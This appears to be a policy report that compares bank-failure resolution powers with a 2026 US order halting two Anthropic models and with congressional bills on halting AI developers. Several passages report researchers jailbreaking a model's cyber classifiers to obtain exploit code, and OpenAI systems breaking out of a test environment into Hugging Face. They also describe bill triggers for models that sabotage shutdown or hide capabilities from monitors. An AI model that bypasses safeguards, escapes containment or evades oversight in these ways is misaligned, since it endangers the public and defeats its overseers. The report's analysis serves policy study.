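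The FDIC's own inspector general also had doubts. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog finds problems with FDIC large bank alternative liquidation program* (2023), the inspector general found that the agency had not kept a consistent focus on the program in more than 12 years and had not fully established key parts of it. This is troubling because officials might have to use the power over a single weekend.

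American Banker argues that wiping out a parent company's debts makes its accounts look healthier but does not produce any cash for the bank and the other subsidiaries to pay their bills. That cash has to come from somewhere else, which in a crisis probably means the Treasury. The FDIC answers that the largest banks now hold more resources in advance and can estimate what each subsidiary would need. It also treats the fund as a temporary backstop that the firm would repay once private lenders returned. Both sides seem to agree that the plan may depend on a very large public loan in its first days, but they disagree about how worrying that is.

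### When many firms are in trouble together

Even if the FDIC can handle one giant failure, it may have to handle several. *Confronting Financial Crisis* (Gordon and Muller, 2012) argued that Title II is the wrong tool for that situation. Resolving firms one at a time works if only one firm is in trouble. If many firms have made the same bad investments and the government seizes the first, creditors of the others see that they may be next to lose money. They pull out, and more firms fail. The government could end up running much of the financial industry, which is why the paper called Title II a "nationalization strategy". *Dodd-Frank's Dangers and the Case for a Systemic Emergency Insurance Fund* (Gordon, 2010) had already described the approach as dangerously flawed within weeks of the act's passage.

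A takeover usually ends with a sale to a healthier company, but in a general crisis the buyer may soon be in trouble too. In late September 2008, the FDIC agreed to help Citigroup buy Wachovia, another large bank, by partly guaranteeing $312 billion of Wachovia's assets. It dropped the plan when Wells Fargo made an offer that needed no FDIC help. Less than two months later, Citigroup itself was in danger of failing, and the government partly guaranteed $306 billion of Citigroup's assets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

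Gordon and Muller proposed a standing emergency fund, paid for by financial firms and overseen by regulators, that could support the industry without seizing its members one by one. Firms would share the cost of a crisis, so each would have a reason to warn regulators about dangers building up elsewhere. The fund would also exist before the crisis, and the government would not have to ask a frightened Congress for money. (In September 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the first bank rescue bill, and stock prices plunged.)

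Defenders of Title II reply that the single point of entry strategy keeps a firm's bank and trading businesses open, so its failure should disrupt other firms much less than a normal bankruptcy would. The Federal Reserve also requires the largest banks to issue long-term debt that can absorb losses, and the holders of that debt cannot join a run because they cannot demand early repayment. Defenders add that Title II does not have to stop a panic by itself, because the Federal Reserve can still lend to solvent firms through broad-based programs while the FDIC winds down those that cannot be saved.

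These replies weaken the objection but do not fully answer it. Short-term creditors, unlike long-term ones, can pull their money out quickly, and they may not wait to find out which firms are solvent. The FDIC's published plan describes the failure of one giant bank and does not show how the agency would find enough managers, buyers and cash if three failed in the same month. The charge on surviving firms would be hardest to collect when few of them were strong, though the FDIC could spread it over a longer period.

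Like the officials of 2008, the law professor Kathryn Judge thinks the government's tools are inadequate. Her proposal, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Guarantor of Last Resort* (2019), would let the Treasury secretary issue emergency guarantees to halt a panic, subject to procedures, reports and a time limit. *FEMA for Finance*, a commentary on the proposal, explains that the guarantees would give officials time to work out what was wrong. Hal Scott, another law professor, would restore some of the Federal Reserve's lost lending power. Any of these changes would bring back some moral hazard, though Judge's time limit might help to contain it.

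Halting AI developers one after another could have a similar effect, since after each order the remaining developers would see that they might be next and should hurry.

### March 2023

The closest test of these arguments came in March 2023, when several US banks ran into trouble within days of each other. Over one weekend, officials combined takeovers of individual banks with a program open to the whole industry. This did not test Title II directly, because Title II excludes insured banks. Under a separate law, state or federal regulators close a failing insured bank and the FDIC takes it over.

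Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets and many customers in the technology industry. It had invested much of its deposits in long-term government and mortgage bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value as rates rose. On Wednesday, March 8, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

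At first the FDIC followed its normal procedure. Deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit. The FDIC promised full access to insured deposits by Monday. Customers with more than $250,000 would get part of their uninsured money within a week and would then have to wait for the FDIC to sell the bank's assets. Many of these customers were companies that needed the money to pay their staff.

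The run spread to other banks with large uninsured deposits. On Sunday, March 12, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced the same evening that every depositor at both banks would have access to all their money on Monday.

That promise required the systemic risk exception. The FDIC must normally handle a bank failure in the way that costs its insurance fund the least, which often means uninsured depositors lose money. The exception lets it choose a more expensive method if doing so would reduce serious harm to US financial stability. Officials approve the exception by a vote much like the one in Title II. The FDIC cites the speed of the 2023 decisions as evidence that the agencies could also use Title II quickly.

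Citigroup's 2008 guarantee had relied on the same exception, but Citigroup stayed open and kept its owners. Dodd-Frank now limits the exception to banks that the FDIC has already taken over, so Congress extended the rule behind Title II to ordinary banks. Shareholders of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature got no protection, and senior managers lost their jobs. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company filed for bankruptcy on March 17.

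### What the lending program added

On the same Sunday, the Federal Reserve used Section 13(3) to create the Bank Term Funding Program. Any eligible bank, savings association or credit union could borrow for up to a year against Treasury bonds and certain other safe securities. The Federal Reserve valued the securities at par, the amount they would pay at maturity, even though many would have sold for much less. A bank facing withdrawals could therefore raise cash without selling its bonds at a loss, the step that had started the run on Silicon Valley Bank. The Treasury put up $25 billion to cover possible losses.

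The takeovers and the program solved different problems. The takeovers removed the people in charge of two banks that had already lost their customers' confidence. The program's cheap one-year loans could not have done that, and banks already in receivership could not have used them. The program reached banks that had not failed. Seizing those banks would have been absurd, but their customers knew that the banks held bonds with the same kind of losses.

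It is hard to say how much of the calm that followed was due to the program, because officials introduced it at nearly the same time as their other measures. By March 15, banks had borrowed only $11.9 billion from it, compared with $152.9 billion from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's ordinary facility for lending to banks. The program may still have reassured people who received no money from it. The promise to protect all depositors at two banks probably mattered as well, because customers elsewhere could guess that the government would do the same for them.

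Neither tool saved First Republic, a California bank that served wealthy households. On March 16, eleven large banks deposited $30 billion there to show support. On April 24, First Republic revealed that its other customers had withdrawn about $100 billion in the first quarter. The lending program was of limited use because it accepted only certain securities, and most of the bank's assets were loans, especially large mortgages. Regulators closed the bank on May 1, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan the same day. It had about $229 billion in assets, more than Silicon Valley Bank.

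The FDIC did not need the systemic risk exception this time, because JPMorgan took on all the deposits. The agency estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $13 billion. An ordinary takeover was enough once the wider panic had eased and a strong buyer was available. This fits Gordon and Muller's view that resolving firms one by one works when the trouble is limited. It also supports their critics' claim that general lending can create those conditions.

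### Who paid, and who objected

The law required banks to repay what the systemic risk exception cost the insurance fund. In November 2023 the FDIC approved a special assessment to recover an estimated $16.3 billion, the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. It planned to collect this over eight quarters, starting in 2024, and to adjust the total as its estimate of the losses changed. The charge was based on each bank's uninsured deposits, with the first $5 billion exempt. About 114 banking organizations had to pay, and those with more than $50 billion in assets owed most of it.

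The FDIC reasoned that large banks with many uninsured deposits had gained the most from the rescue of uninsured depositors. Charging banks on that basis is fairer than charging them all equally. But a bank that had managed its risks well still had to help pay for two that had not, as it might after a Title II takeover.

Some critics thought officials had used the exception too readily. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the 2008 crisis, questioned whether two banks of this size could threaten a banking system with more than $20 trillion in assets. If they could not, the government had taught large depositors that they did not need to check whether their bank was sound. But officials had to decide before they could know how far the run would go, and letting it continue could have cost much more than the assessment.

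The lending program drew complaints about its terms. It valued bonds at par, so it lent some banks more than their collateral would sell for, which rewarded those that had ignored the danger of rising rates. Late in 2023, the program's interest rate fell below the rate the Federal Reserve paid banks on their deposits there. Opening the program to all banks had avoided favoritism, but it also let banks that did not need help borrow from the Federal Reserve, deposit the money back there and keep the difference. Borrowing climbed above $160 billion in January 2024, long after the panic was over. The Federal Reserve then raised the rate for new loans, and it stopped making them on March 11.

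First Republic's sale also worried people because it made the largest bank in the country even larger. Selling a failed firm to a strong competitor is often the cheapest way to resolve it, but it can make the buyer's own failure more dangerous.

In the Senate on March 16, 2023, Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma raised the issue of fairness, asking Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen whether small banks in his state would get the same protection for their uninsured deposits. Yellen replied that a bank would get it only if the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary decided that failing to protect its depositors would create systemic risk. A business with more than $250,000 in a small bank therefore had a reason to move its money to a bigger one.

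## What happened when the US government halted one developer's models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone. Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and on June 30 he dropped the license requirement, 18 days after imposing it. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and the effects soon reached OpenAI too.

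### Before the letter

Anthropic had released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday, June 9. Both are built on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners that defend computer networks. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous cybersecurity work. Anyone who broke through all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5.

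Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, found a way past some of them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government then learned of their report.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Part of Sacks's account has some support from Politico, which reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government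 standoff*). Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so the argument was probably short.

### What the letter required

Lutnick's letter took effect at once and was to last "until further notice". He threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic failed to comply but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

"Foreign national" meant anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered customers in both allied and hostile countries, as well as Anthropic engineers working on visas. Rozenshtein pointed out that keeping foreign staff away from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

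American customers could formally have kept using both models, but a partial restriction has the effect of a complete ban when a company cannot meet its conditions in the time allowed.

### Was Fable 5 unusually dangerous?

Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. He described the order as a last resort and said the company had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

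Anthropic tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, had agreed that the company's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after it changed them. If that is accurate, the department's testers thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate.

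These tests do not completely answer the government's concern, because a trick that extracts something harmless may be a first step toward one that extracts something dangerous. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests, so a small breach would expose only routine work. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior, though the company conceded that somebody probably would in the future. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this bypass, but the government's general worry was sound.

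The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same things. Officials could use a scale like this to decide when to act, though it would be safer if someone other than the developers wrote it.

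### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He let organizations on an attached list use Mythos 5, and extended this access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed restricted.

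Four days later Lutnick told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other conditions, to look for security risks proactively and address them.

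The most concrete change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic made four broader commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- to report significant jailbreaks quickly;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
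- to work toward a common, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle, whether or not the order was lawful. It had recently filed for a public stock listing, and investors had just valued it at $965 billion. Bove notes that the chance of the government switching off Anthropic's models again could create uncertainty about the listing.

### How the letter bound one company

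Lutnick used an "is informed" letter under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Before imposing a new rule, an agency normally has to publish a draft and take public comments, which can take months. With an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export, and the requirement binds that company immediately. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

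Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licenses, did not have to approve the letter. One department halted Fable 5 alone, whereas seizing a failing financial firm requires votes by two agencies, a decision by the Treasury secretary and written findings. The best argument for this arrangement is speed, because an attacker with a working bypass could do serious damage while agencies deliberated. But if the letter is private, other developers have no way to know what standard they have to meet.

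BIS could have used a broader control. Mayer Brown suggests that it could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control on every model that has them, using a holding category for newly controlled items. All developers would then know which models were covered. Defining those features might have taken longer than officials thought they had, but BIS could still do so for future models.

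The letter cited two legal grounds. One provision lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using those grounds to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

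### Is answering a prompt an export?

The government's case also depends on treating use of a model as an export. Under the rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule is simple to apply to a foreign engineer who receives secret source code, but much harder to apply to a customer who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer, because the customer never sees the model's weights or source code.

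Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call that exchange a release. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. That January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

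The government could answer that using a model can reveal a good deal about it. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreign person as a deemed export.

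Rozenshtein also noted that the regulations define technology broadly enough that an answer from Fable 5 might itself count, if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled tool for cyberattacks. The user plainly receives the answer, so this theory avoids the argument about release. But it fits the letter poorly, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous category of answers.

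Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. A week later Lutnick withdrew the requirement, before any court had ruled on whether he could impose it.

### Defenders and critics

Some people thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. It had called an earlier version of Mythos too dangerous to release widely, then sold the public a model built on the same technology. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. Days before the letter, Amodei had also argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, though he wanted outside assessment and protection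 against political favoritism.

The order's defenders can also point out that the government acted within days of the release, restored access for critical users after two weeks, and withdrew the restriction once it was satisfied. When Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

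Many critics suspected the government of acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop British customers from using American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers at American companies would return to China.

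In Congress, the complaints were more about procedure. In a June 18 letter to the department, members wrote that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making policy through private letters when open rules could apply equally to everyone. His objection does not depend on whether officials held a grudge.

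### Where Anthropic's customers went

Monthly figures suggest that Anthropic kept most of its business during the shutdown. Ramp, an expense-management company, tracks the share of US businesses that pay each AI developer. Its June index put Anthropic at 41% and OpenAI at 39.5%, according to Sensemaker. By July, Anthropic had reached 43.5%, while OpenAI had barely changed, at 39.7%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. The monthly changes imply that Anthropic stood at about 42.4% in June, so it probably gained paying customers in the month of the order. These figures would not show whether businesses kept their Claude subscriptions but moved some work to another company's model.

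Spending data might show some of that movement. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a service that passes requests from software applications to many developers' models. Anthropic received 61% of spending on the service in June and 65.1% in July, when Fable 5 was back, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'*. Some customers may have spent elsewhere in June, but the four-point difference could also be ordinary variation.

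Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 29% of the text passing through Vercel's service in June, up from 11% in April. The order may explain little of this increase, because the comparison starts two months before it was issued. Open-weight models also received less than 4% of the spending, so they were probably doing low-cost, high-volume work that few customers would have given to Fable 5.

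Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days before the order. Even in its first month back, it made up only 6% of the tokens (units of text) that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic. Ramp attributes this to the price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's best model. Anthropic's Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model launched in late July, soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026).

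Anthropic's main loss may have been time ahead of its competitors. By July 12, OpenAI's new models were roughly level with Fable 5, according to Evans (2026). Anthropic's advantage had lasted about a month, and for more than half of that time customers could not use the model.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5. It offered the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, only to selected partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had shown the models to the government and was limiting access at the government's request. About 20 organizations had access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

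OpenAI sent officials the names of customers, and the officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that two White House offices had raised concerns. The administration believed a slower release would let US intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals or hostile governments had the models. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol fell below the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and building blocks for an attack, but had not assembled a complete working attack by itself.

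This was a request, with no license requirement or stated penalty. OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's best models off the market. It called its cooperation a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path, which made it hard for developers who heard him to treat a request as optional.

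The restriction on OpenAI weakens the claim that the government only wanted to punish Anthropic, but it does not show that the two companies were treated equally. OpenAI could negotiate before its launch and choose which customers to propose, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the emerging system a "backdoor licensing regime". Critics of the system noted that it had no published criteria and no way to appeal.

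### What was binding by December

President Trump's executive order of June 2 is the closest thing to a formal federal process for releasing models. It directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. As of early December 2026, no federal statute required a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

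On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amazon, whose researchers' findings had led to the June order, did not sign. The accord's four commitments center on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as self-regulation. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

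Trump then formed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, it told AI companies in October to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 the White House published dates for the accord's commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

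| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

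Unlike the June letters, these commitments apply to all six companies, but they are voluntary. An auditor who found a serious danger could not order a halt under them. The Commerce Department could still try to impose one with another "is informed" letter, but that letter would face the same legal doubts as the first. The companies have also set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

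## Whom could the bills now before Congress halt?

None of the bills before Congress in early December 2026 would let an official stop every frontier developer with one emergency order. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act apply to one company at a time, and a sponsor of the draft SAFE AI Act calls its emergency power "targeted". Two other powers would cover the whole industry, but neither is an emergency power. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, and the SAFE AI draft would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

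This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Hashim and colleagues note that sponsors would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats are about to take over. The bills' wording may well change as a result.

### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on July 23, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's training, internal use or release of a frontier model, but only if the secretary first finds that this work presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

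Under the July text from the House of Representatives, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
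- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means present or impending, so the secretary doesn't have to wait until someone is hurt.

Anthropic's main defense in June, that rival models had the same capability, would be weaker under this bill. The definition excludes information only if the public can already get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer could still try that defense under the weapons clause, which has no such qualification.

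Halting a developer would take two stages. The secretary can issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate to allow it. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. It lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, each time with a new finding based on current facts. The secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed.

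The secretary makes all these decisions and must consult a new under secretary for AI security, but can overrule that person. The bill relies on deadlines instead of a second agency's consent, so the government must justify itself again every 90 days.

The secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, or allow use only with specified safeguards, instead of switching a model off completely. Under section 8, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have exempted the approved users of Mythos 5 from the start.

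Each violation of an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, and each day would count as a new violation. One continuing violation could cost up to $3.65 billion a year, less than half a percent of Anthropic's recent valuation. The criminal penalties may deter executives more, because anyone who willfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

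### How far a section 8 order reaches

Each order covers one developer, but it can name several of its models and extends to models derived from them. The secretary could issue orders against three companies on the same day, but each order would need its own determination about that company's model.

The computing threshold could leave out some dangerous models. The under secretary may raise it above 10²⁶ operations but may not lower it. If better training methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, section 8 would not apply to that model until Congress changed the law.

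It is also unclear whether an order could stop a training run early. The bill covers a company from the start of training, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company ordered to stop halfway could argue that it did not yet have a frontier model.

The secretary would also need to learn of the danger. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire outside verifiers. A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. For smaller developers, the government would depend more on the companies' own incident reports.

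### Would the exclusivity clause rule out a pause?

The July bill makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a developer's work on a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A limit imposed in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

Read literally, this rules out an emergency industry-wide pause. Suppose the President ordered every company to stop training models above a certain size because one company might soon build something nobody could control. The order would restrict frontier development on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk without following section 8, which requires every order to identify a developer and a model, so the companies could lawfully ignore it.

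The government would have a few ways around the clause. For example, the commerce secretary could issue a separate order against each developer, which is practical when only a handful of companies work at the frontier. But the required finding doesn't cover every reason for a pause. If officials feared that competition was pushing the whole field to move too fast, they might be unable to show that any particular company's model posed an imminent risk.

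Officials could also give a different reason for a pause. The clause applies only to actions that rest wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a pause that addressed a slower danger or an ordinary national security concern. If an order is unexplained, like Lutnick's June letter, a court might have to work out the official's reasons before deciding whether the clause applied. Perversely, the government would have more freedom to pause the industry for a lesser danger than for the gravest one.

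Congress could pass a separate law authorizing a pause, as long as it expressly referred to section 8. States could act too, since the clause binds only federal officials.

This is the reverse of the Dodd-Frank rule for emergency loans, which is meant to prevent favoritism. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent officials from using halt orders to persecute a company by requiring evidence against each one. The risk of persecution is a good reason to stop officials from improvising with export-control law, as they did in June, but a much weaker reason to forbid a general order, which is harder to use against a company they dislike. Congress could keep the protection and still allow a pause by adding a second kind of order, based on a finding about a whole class of models.

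### What the revised version changed

Trahan has since issued a revised FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting requirements on developers. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place. It still relies on independent verifiers and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards.

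Their comparison does not cover the 45-day and 90-day limits, derived models, penalties or the exclusivity clause, so those details come from the July text and may have changed. Other members also wanted additions. According to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed in August for new language on containing models after OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face.

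### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded to the same break-in with their own bill, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would give the emergency power to the homeland security secretary, who would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

The bill would require every company it covers to have the technical ability, before anything goes wrong, to stop a model, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut the whole system down. This would make it technically possible to shut down every covered company's models, but the bill would not let anyone order such a shutdown.

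The secretary could act only after a "covered incident" at the company concerned. Any of these would count:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- people lose control of it.

The thresholds for deaths and damage are much lower than in the FRONTIER Act, but the harm must already have happened. The provisions on hiding and sabotage partly make up for this, because they could give the secretary a warning before anyone is hurt. Incidents during structured safety tests don't count. The OpenAI break-in would be hard to classify under that rule, because the models started inside a test environment but attacked companies outside it.

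The secretary could match the response to the threat. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) lists the options as throttling a model's capabilities, limiting access, suspending operations and shutting the system down completely. A company that ignored a shutdown order could have to pay up to $20 million a day, twice the civil penalty in the FRONTIER Act. The government would also have to check that the company had complied, which the July FRONTIER text does not require.

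The bill has two serious gaps. It gives no power to stop training, so a company could shut down a dangerous model and keep training its successor. It also sets no time limit on an order and no procedure for deciding when to end one. A company could appeal within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

The coverage thresholds leave out some important developers. A model is covered only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power, and a company is covered only if it earns at least $500 million a year from such models. Safe Superintelligence, a research company that does not offer its models to others, would be exempt however capable its systems became. Meta might be exempt too, because it uses its models largely in its own products and earns little from selling access. Even if the bill covered the developer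 of an open-weight model, a shutdown order could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

A threshold in dollars also rises in effect as chips get cheaper, because $100 million buys more computing power. A model the bill covers today could fall below the threshold in a few years. The bill provides for yearly updates to its definitions, which could correct this.

### Approval before release: the MONITOR Act

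Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model, so a developer would have to wait if the decision were delayed. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the government intervened.

This requirement would apply to every developer of advanced models, but the regulator would decide on one model at a time. If it found a danger that several models shared, it could refuse all of them, or delay its decisions until it understood the problem. That would amount to an industry-wide pause on new releases, and the regulator would not have to prove that any one company was at fault. The criteria in the bill would determine whether it could lawfully withhold approval for that reason.

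A release requirement does little about models that companies use only internally, such as the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The comparison fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6, but a statute would turn an informal request into a legal duty for every company.

### Halt now, limit growth later: the SAFE AI draft

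Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. They published a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only one of the three newest proposals with support from both parties.

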